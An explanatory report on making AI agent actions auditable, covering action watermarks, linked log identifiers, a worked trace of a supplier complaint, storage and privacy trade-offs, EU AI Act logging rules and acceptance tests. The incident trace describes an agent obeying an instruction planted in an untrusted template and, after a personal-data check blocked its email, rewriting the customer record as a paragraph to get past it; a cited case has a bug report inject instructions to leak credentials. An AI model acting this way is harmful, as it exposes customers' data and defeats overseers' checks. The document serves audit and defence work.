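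The order of passages in a text doesn't show how the agents communicated. If the database agent's passage comes before the writing agent's, the two may have exchanged ten messages or none. Nian and colleagues state that they recover only the order of the segments, not the communication between agents.

The test also used text that kept each agent's own words. In the four-agent version of the supplier's email, the writing agent produced the whole message. IET would therefore identify only that agent and miss the planning and checking agents, whose mistakes also contributed.

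The text also can't show whether anyone approved the email or whether the agents followed company policy. *Auditable Agents* notes that recovery with IET likewise can't check policies or repair altered records, and concludes that it is no substitute for good logging.

IET also assumes that every agent is honest and uses its own key. The signal holds up fairly well when personal details are redacted or part of the text is lost, but heavy rewriting weakens it.

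### Why tool calls lose a text watermark

A watermark in tokens does little to identify which agent took an action. *Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Alice bookmarked a post with the tag '#TravelInspiration'". The software turns this into two actions, "bookmarking" and "tagging", and most of the words that carried the watermark are lost.

An, Park and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* that a watermark in an agent's tokens is lost at two points. The model uses many tokens to express one decision, and a small bias on each token mostly changes the wording rather than which tool the agent calls. The platform then usually hides the tokens. In a survey they cite of 29 commercial agent platforms, 82.8% showed only the final actions.

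Some arguments of a tool call are still ordinary text. The body of the supplier's email could carry a text watermark, but the tool's name and the supplier's address could not.

### Marking the choice of action

Agent Guide, from April 2025, puts the watermark in the agent's decisions. In its test, a simulated social media user could like, bookmark, share, comment on, browse or download a post. The method favours a subset of actions, like a green list, but uses the secret key and the round number to select that subset. The detector calculates a z-score from the number of choices that fall in the favoured subset.

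Over 50 rounds, marked agents had average z-scores of 4.2 to 4.7, well above the threshold of 2. Since half the options were selected each round, these scores mean the agents chose a selected option about 40 times instead of the expected 25. That takes a much stronger bias than the smallest the method allows, which multiplies the probabilities of selected options by 1.5. The smallest bias would raise an even chance to 60% and give an average z-score of only 1.4.

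Agent Guide did much worse when An and colleagues tested it against their own watermark. It never reached their 1% detection threshold in any of nine combinations of models and tasks. It also derives each subset from the number of the round, so if one step is missing from the record, the detector compares every later action with the wrong subset. An and colleagues' watermark derives each subset from the previous three actions, so a missing step affects at most four comparisons.

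A watermark that pushes an agent towards certain actions can also make it worse at its tasks. *AgentMark* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, January 2026) tested a biased watermark on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell from 89.5% to 78.8%. With the paper's own method, also called AgentMark, the share was 89.3%.

AgentMark avoids the loss by keeping the agent's probabilities unchanged, much as Gumbel-max sampling does for tokens. It separates the choice of what to do, such as which tool to use, from the details of how to do it, and marks only the choice. Suppose the agent gives the database a probability of 0.6 and the shared folder 0.4. The key makes the software do one of two things:

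- In 20% of cases, it picks the database, and the choice carries no information.
- In the other 80%, it picks either tool with equal chance, and the next bit of a hidden identifier, scrambled with the key, decides which.

The agent then uses the database in 20% + 40% = 60% of cases, as before, and each choice carries 0.8 bits on average.

Each hidden bit gives an equation that combines several bits of the identifier. A detector can recover the identifier from any large enough set of surviving steps, as long as their equations are different enough. It also needs spare bits to rule out chance matches. With $k$ spare bits, the false positive rate is about $2^{-k}$, so eight bring it below 1%.

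A 64-bit identifier therefore takes about 72 bits. AgentMark embeds an average of about 25 bits per ALFWorld task, so the identifier needs roughly three tasks. On ToolBench, where agents use real online services, each task carries only 4.9 bits, so it needs about 15. Ji, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Behavioral Watermarking*, found that even pooling 20 ToolBench runs may not be enough. Of 30 such sets, only 23 could carry AgentMark's 64-bit identifier. They calculate that their own watermark needs at least 422 steps to carry a 128-bit identifier.

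AgentMark can work when steps are missing from the log, but it requires a detailed record of the remaining steps. For each one, the detector needs the agent's choice, the full list of probabilities and the exact context. A company that kept all of that would probably know which agent it was running, so the method is most useful when part of a detailed log is lost.

### TRACE's two marks

TRACE, from July 2026, places two separate marks in a run and tests whether the run came from an agent that used a particular key. It doesn't carry an identifier.

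The first mark is in the choice of action. TRACE uses the same formula as Gumbel-max sampling, with actions in place of tokens, and derives the key for each choice from the actions just before it. An unmarked decision scores 1 on average. A marked decision scores at least

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2}H$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the choice, so a decision with only one possible action carries no signal.

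The second mark is in the number of log entries. After some decisions, the software adds an entry that repeats information the agent already has. The key and the decision's position determine which decisions get an extra entry. The detector counts the entries after each decision and checks them against the expected pattern. An unmarked log has a one-half chance of matching at each decision, so 30 matches in a row would happen by chance about once in a billion.

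ALFWorld runs have 23 to 25 decisions each, and one run was often enough for detection. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first mark identified 87% to 94% of single runs and the second 85% to 86%. ToolBench tasks have only about 1.4 usable decisions each, and a single run was not enough, but the second mark identified every group of ten runs.

Neither mark noticeably reduced the share of tasks completed. The second adds 11 or 12 log entries per ALFWorld task. An auditor who doesn't know about these entries could mistake them for real results.

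### How much evidence 40 decisions provide

Suppose an agent makes 40 decisions. In 20 of them, only one tool makes sense, and in the other 20, two tools are equally good. TRACE's first mark gives the forced decisions an average score of 1 and the others an average of 1.5.

If the detector can leave out the forced decisions, a marked run scores 30 on average, compared with 20 for an unmarked run, and a score of 30 has a p-value of about 0.022. If the detector includes all 40 decisions, the averages are 50 for a marked run and 40 for an unmarked run, and the p-value rises to about 0.065, because the forced decisions add noise but no signal. Gao and colleagues leave out a decision only when a single action was available, so a decision that was forced because the other available tools were pointless would still count toward the score.

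Even in the better case, one run would pass a test at the 1% level only about a third of the time. Pooling four such runs, with 80 usable decisions, would raise that to more than 95%.

With AgentMark, the same 20 choices would carry 20 bits. Setting aside eight spare bits leaves 12 for the identifier, which is enough to distinguish 4,096 agents but far short of 64 bits.

TRACE's second mark is much stronger here because it doesn't depend on how much choice the agent has. The probability of matching all 20 usable decisions by chance is about one in a million. But this mark exists only in the log, and a mail server's own record of the same actions wouldn't contain the extra entries.

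### Tokens, actions or episodes

| Where the identity is | Evidence needed | What remains if records are missing or shortened |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | About 64 tokens to choose among known agents, often hundreds to show that there is a watermark | Any long enough passage can still be tested, but it says little about actions |
| Actions | Dozens of real choices, in order, with the options available each time | The rest of the run, if the key depends on nearby actions, but little after the first gap if it depends on round numbers |
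| Episodes | From one long run to ten or more short ones | Other runs can replace a lost one, if they are known to come from the same agent |

Published results on missing records may apply only to the kind of record that was removed. Gao and colleagues report that TRACE's first mark stayed detectable after 70% of steps were lost, but their tests removed only the results that tools returned and left every decision in the record. The second mark is more sensitive to such losses because it depends on the number of entries.

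Pooling episodes makes a faint signal detectable, but the result then applies to the group and not to each episode in it. Ten pooled runs might show that a reseller's product is another developer's agent. They wouldn't show that the agent sent a particular disputed email, because nine marked runs could produce a positive result even if the tenth came from somewhere else. The investigator also has to know which runs belong together, and that information may have been in the missing log.

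Action watermarks are not yet secure enough to settle a dispute on their own. Ji and colleagues found that marks tied to exact tool names are fragile and that the problem of forgery is only partly solved, so a positive result could sometimes point to the wrong developer.

For the supplier's email, the text is a better place to look for a watermark than the agent's actions, because the report is thousands of tokens long, while the run that produced it may have contained only a handful of real choices. Giving each agent its own database and mail accounts is a simpler way to trace actions than watermarking them, because the servers keep their own logs.

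## Setting up and testing a combined record

A company that kept its logs doesn't need a watermark to identify its own agent, but the log entries have to refer to each other. The supplier's two complaints involve a sentence, a memo, a template, a database row, two attempts to send an email and an approval, and without those references an investigator can't get from one to the next.

### Identifiers that join the records

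Suppose the company had given every entry its own identifier, and had stored with it the identifiers of the earlier entries it depends on:

| Entry | Identifier | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | 2291 | The employee's request, the agent's version and its permissions that day |
| Tool call | 2291-14 | The episode, any earlier attempt, and the source of each argument |
| Document | Returns memo, version 4, with its hash | The call that returned it and the file's origin |
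| Chunk | Chunk 12 of that version | The document |
| Text span | Characters 8,410 to 8,431 of the report | The cited chunk and the type of support |
| Approval | A-771 | The call, and the hash of the message the employee saw |

All the pointers lead from a report back to the sources and actions behind it, which suits an investigator who starts from a complaint. To find every other report that relied on the same memo, the company also needs an index from sources to reports.

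Character positions change when someone edits the report, and chunk 12 of version 4 may be chunk 13 of version 5, so each link should include the quoted words and the hash of the exact version. The email tool should also write the call's identifier into a message header so that the mail server's log contains it. Otherwise someone has to match the two logs by time and recipient.

It helps if one piece of software issues all these identifiers. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) proposes a layer that handles an agent's dealings with tools, data and other agents, and produces audit entries for them. The paper pairs this layer with a written specification of what the application may do and what its parts are, including the points where a person must approve something. If each episode points to the version of the specification in use at the time, an investigator can see what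 the agent was allowed to do.

### Tracing the packaging claim

The model's stored output contains the sentence "New packaging cut returns by a third", so the agent wrote it and the company can skip the watermark test.

The span "cut returns by a third" points to chunk 12 of the returns memo, with the label "inference". The four-sentence chunk gives yearly totals of 1,500 returns before the new packaging and 1,000 after it, and adds that the company had also shortened the return period from 60 days to 30. The memo supports a fall of a third, but not the claim that packaging caused it.

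A link to the whole memo could easily have hidden the problem, because the memo is about the new packaging and contains both totals. A link to just the sentence with the totals would have left out the shorter return period. A search for "third" would have found nothing, because the agent calculated that figure.

To prevent a repeat, the company also needs to know where the agent got the claim, and the useful unit for that is the document. If the claim appears often in reruns with the memo and rarely in reruns without it, the memo is the main source and there is little reason to search the training data. The company can send the supplier a correction and have a person check any future "inference" that states a cause.

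### Tracing the customer record

The disclosed record takes longer to trace, because the cause lies several calls before the email:

| Call | Time | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13:49 | Queried the database for monthly totals |
| 2–11 | 13:50–13:57 | Read ten files, including the memo (call 3) and a report template (call 7) |
| 12 | 13:58 | Queried the database for one customer's full record |
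| 13 | 14:01 | Tried to email the report and the record, but a check for personal data blocked it |
| 14 | 14:02 | Tried again with the record rewritten as a paragraph, and sent it after approval at 14:05 |

The arguments of call 14 show what the supplier received. A one-line summary of the episode would have left this out, and a record copied from a database carries almost no watermark.

Because a source is stored for each argument, the address in call 14 can be traced to one row in the result of call 12. The agent therefore fetched the record with a separate query. If the log showed only that the email used the customer database, call 1 would seem as likely to be the source as call 12.

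The list of calls doesn't show why the agent made that query. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with a coding agent. A hidden instruction in a bug report leads the agent to send a developer's credentials to an outsider and delete the project's history, but every call in the log looks legitimate.

In the supplier's case, the explanation is in the template from call 7, which contains the line "Include one complete customer case". The template came from an outside consultancy, so it is labeled untrusted. A customer's record appears in 16 of 20 reruns with the template and in none of 20 without it. If the agent's whole context had shared one label, the investigator would have learned only that calls 8 to 14 came after something untrusted, and four of those calls were harmless file reads. Removing the template's sentences one at a time could also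 have missed the cause if the template's checklist repeated the instruction.

The reruns don't show whether the consultancy meant any harm. It may have written the template for reports that never leave the company.

Call 14 on its own looks like an ordinary approved email. The episode shows that it was a second attempt to send data a check had just blocked, and that it succeeded because the check detected an address in a table but not in a paragraph.

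The hash in the approval matches the message the agent sent, so nobody added the record after the approval. But the record was at the end of nearly 7,000 words, and the employee had only 3 minutes and 24 seconds to approve them, so they almost certainly didn't read the whole message. The approval entry should also store what the approval screen displayed. If the screen didn't mention the blocked attempt, the employee had little reason to look for personal data.

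Finally, episode 2291 points to version 12 of the agent's permissions. A manager had approved that version three weeks earlier, and it let the agent read full customer records and email any address.

### What each unit shows and hides

| Unit | What it makes detectable | What it hides | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A watermark, once many tokens are added up, or the one word that depended on a source | Whether a claim is true, and who asked for it | Treating one high-scoring token as proof of origin |
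| Text span | Which claim in a sentence lacks support | The context around the source passage | Accepting a close match that leaves out a qualification |
| Document | What the agent read, and whether an outsider supplied it | Which passage mattered | Mistaking a shared topic for support |
| Tool call | What the agent did, with what data and to whom | Why it did it | Blaming the last call, or assuming that a successful call was a permitted one |
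| Episode | Blocked attempts, and permitted calls that break a rule together | Which step to correct | Blaming whoever started the run |

Neither trace needed a record of individual tokens. Such records are most useful when someone without access to the logs has to test a text that has left the company. Even then, a basic watermark detector needs only the text and the key.

### What the records cost to store

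Token records also take the most storage. In a long episode, 200 tool calls at 3 kB each take 0.6 MB. If the model writes 100,000 tokens and the company stores 20 alternatives for each, at 8 bytes per alternative (four for the token's ID and four for its probability), the token records take 16 MB, about 27 times as much.

A company that runs 10,000 such episodes a day would generate 6 GB of call data and 160 GB of token alternatives daily. Keeping both for two years would take about 121 TB. Keeping the call data for two years but the token alternatives for only 30 days would take about 9 TB.

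Three kilobytes is enough for a typical query or short email, but not for the text of a long file. The company can store each version of a file once and refer to it by its hash. If an AI reads the same 100 kB memo in 1,000 episodes, separate copies would take 100 MB, while one copy and 1,000 hashes of 32 bytes would take 0.13 MB.

The token alternatives would show how much the output could have varied at each point, which helps with some watermark tests and with estimating a document's influence. Few disputes will depend on this information, so a company could reasonably keep it only for episodes that end in an irreversible action, or not keep it at all.

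Fine-grained records need to be kept for longer than complaints usually take to arrive. If 95% of complaints arrive within 30 days, deleting full texts on day 31 means one complaint in 20 comes too late for a full reconstruction. Before deletion, the software should save the small results that depend on those texts, such as the link from each claim to its chunk and the source of each argument. Once a complaint arrives, the software should keep everything the episode points to, including the exact versions of the files.

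### Personal data in the log

Logging full arguments and results made the second trace possible, but it also put the customer's address in the log at least four times: in the result of call 12, in both emails, and in the copy stored for approval. Anyone who can read such a log can see far more than the supplier did. Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a constraint on how a company collects, keeps and redacts evidence, rather than as part of auditability itself. That seems right, but the designer still has to settle the conflict between detailed logs and privacy.

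If the supplier forwards the email, the company can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log. A match proves that the texts are the same, though nobody can read the email from the hash alone. But one changed character prevents a match, and mail servers often add a footer. If the log has separate hashes for the body and each attachment, a change to one doesn't prevent the others from matching.

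Hashes of short values have the opposite weakness, because someone can guess the value. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second can try them all in ten seconds. The usual remedy is to hash the text $m$ together with a long random number $s$, called a salt:

$$h = H(s, m)$$

The company stores $s$ and $m$ outside the log and only $h$ inside it. If it later has to erase the customer's data, it deletes $s$ and $m$. Nobody can then recover the text by guessing, and the log's hash chain and signatures remain valid because $h$ hasn't changed. Erasing an address written directly in a log entry would break the chain.

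A hash can't be used to answer questions nobody anticipated, such as whether the email contained any personal data. The log should also describe the data, for example "one customer: name, home address, order history". A reviewer can then decide whether the email broke the rule on customer data without the log storing the address. The description should come from the database columns the agent queried, because software that scans the finished email could make the same mistake as the check that missed the address in call 14.

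A workable arrangement is to keep identifiers, descriptions, hashes and approvals for a long time and let auditors read them, but to keep full texts only briefly and limit access to a few named investigators. The drawback is that an investigator who starts after the full texts are deleted can establish that the email disclosed an address, and which template the agent had read, but can't read either text unless someone else kept a copy.

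### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's duty to mark generated text already applies, but its logging duties, which cover only high-risk systems, don't. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I, it is now 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the postponement to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

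| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever builds the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Providers, who put the system on the market | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and monitor the system |

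*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the log to cover events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, the provider's monitoring after sale, and the deployer's monitoring in use. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The fields are the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The article sets no unit for any other system, so a company could log whole episodes or single calls.

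The six-month retention period is a minimum. According to both Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, the period must suit the system's purpose, and other law, especially data protection law, can change it. The Digital Omnibus also restates that data protection law applies to personal data handled under the Act. A company with a high-risk system therefore can't assume that it may delete full arguments after 30 days, or that the Act entitles it to keep them for years. It needs a written reason for each field's retention period.

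A high-risk system in use before the new dates is covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The European Union may also limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for Annex I products where a product law already gives equal protection.

The agent that writes returns reports is probably not high-risk, so none of these duties would apply to it. The company might still have to preserve evidence, because the Digital Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to order operators under its supervision to keep data and documents. If the company deletes records automatically, it needs a way to suspend deletion when it receives such an order.

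### Logging standards

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI logging, and EN 18229-1, a related European one, are meant to fill in the detail. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical content and the European one connects it to the AI Act, so a company that follows the European standard can be presumed to comply with the Act.

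Neither ISO/IEC 24970 nor EN 18229-1 was final in June 2026. Smith put the first at the final draft stage and the second at the earlier enquiry stage, and BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a British draft dated 28 May. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, refers to "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international version has since come out or is about to, but it still lists the European version as a final draft. A company can use the drafts as a guide, but shouldn't expect a presumption of compliance from them yet.

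The draft standards probably won't settle the choice of unit either. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a document to use alongside a risk management system. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, EN 18229-1 includes requirements for using risk management to identify which events to log. So designers would still have to start by listing what could go wrong.

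### Acceptance tests

A company should test its records before relying on them, and set the pass marks before seeing the results. It can't just adopt a standard set of tests. Of the 50 papers that Chen and colleagues reviewed, 11 describe attacks and 12 describe defences, but only three are audits and two deal with operations.

In Nian and colleagues' framework for the pass marks, a run is auditable if its record meets the company's minimum values for seven measures. These include coverage, fidelity, the strength of protection against changes, the share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility, and the share of policies for which the record shows whether the run complied. The researchers also suggest measuring how long it takes to detect a violation and to verify the log, but these times don't affect whether a run counts as auditable.

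**Policy questions.** Suppose the company has 20 rules that software can check, and five of them depend on approvals. If the log omits approvals, only 15 of the rules (75%) can be decided. Recording approvals makes all 20 decidable in principle, but some fields may be empty in practice. The company should therefore apply all 20 rules to 100 real episodes and count how many of the 2,000 verdicts are undecided. Each rule needs its own pass mark, because an overall score of 98% could still mean that the rule on external emails was undecidable in 40 of the 100 episodes. The test should also include staged episodes with known answers, because a definite verdict can be wrong.

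**Planted passages.** Planting marked passages helps in choosing a search's window size, and it also works as an acceptance test. With 100 passages of 400 tokens, the company could require the search to find at least 90. A search that finds 95% of such passages in the long run would pass about 99% of the time, and one that finds 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. The test also needs unmarked documents to check for false alarms. With a false positive rate of 1%, 300 of them should produce about three alarms, and more than seven would be a good reason to suspect the software. Citations need a similar test, in which someone changes a figure or a cause in a supported sentence and sees whether the checker flags the change.

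**Planted untrusted documents.** A tester places a file from an outside address in the shared folder, with a harmless instruction such as adding a certain word to the subject line. The record should label the file as untrusted and link it to the email, but not to unrelated calls. If the agent ignores the instruction, the record isn't tested, and a scripted agent that always obeys avoids this problem. Some of the files should affect only the choice of tool. If the record catches all of 60 planted influences, the true miss rate is probably below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 planted influences with none missed.

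The company stages an incident like the supplier's, with outgoing email switched off, and gives the record to an investigator who did not help build it. The investigator has to name the call that disclosed the data, the document that prompted it, the approver and the rule in force. The company should repeat the exercise after the full texts have expired, to find out which of these the investigator can still identify from the remaining record. It should also delete one entry and alter another. Comparing the log with the mail server's should reveal the deletion, and the hash chain should reveal the alteration.

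A replay also tests whether anyone can find the logs. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs.

For the returns agent, the pass marks might look like this:

| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Policy questions | Each rule decidable in 99 of 100 episodes, and in every episode for external emails |
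| Planted passages | At least 90 of 100 found, and at most seven alarms in 300 unmarked documents |
| Planted untrusted documents | All 60 influences linked, and at most one unrelated call in 20 wrongly linked |
| Replayed incidents | The right call, document and approver named in nine of ten incidents, within one working day |

The pass marks should be stricter for an agent that can make payments than for one that only drafts text. The company should rerun the tests whenever it changes the model, a tool or the log format.
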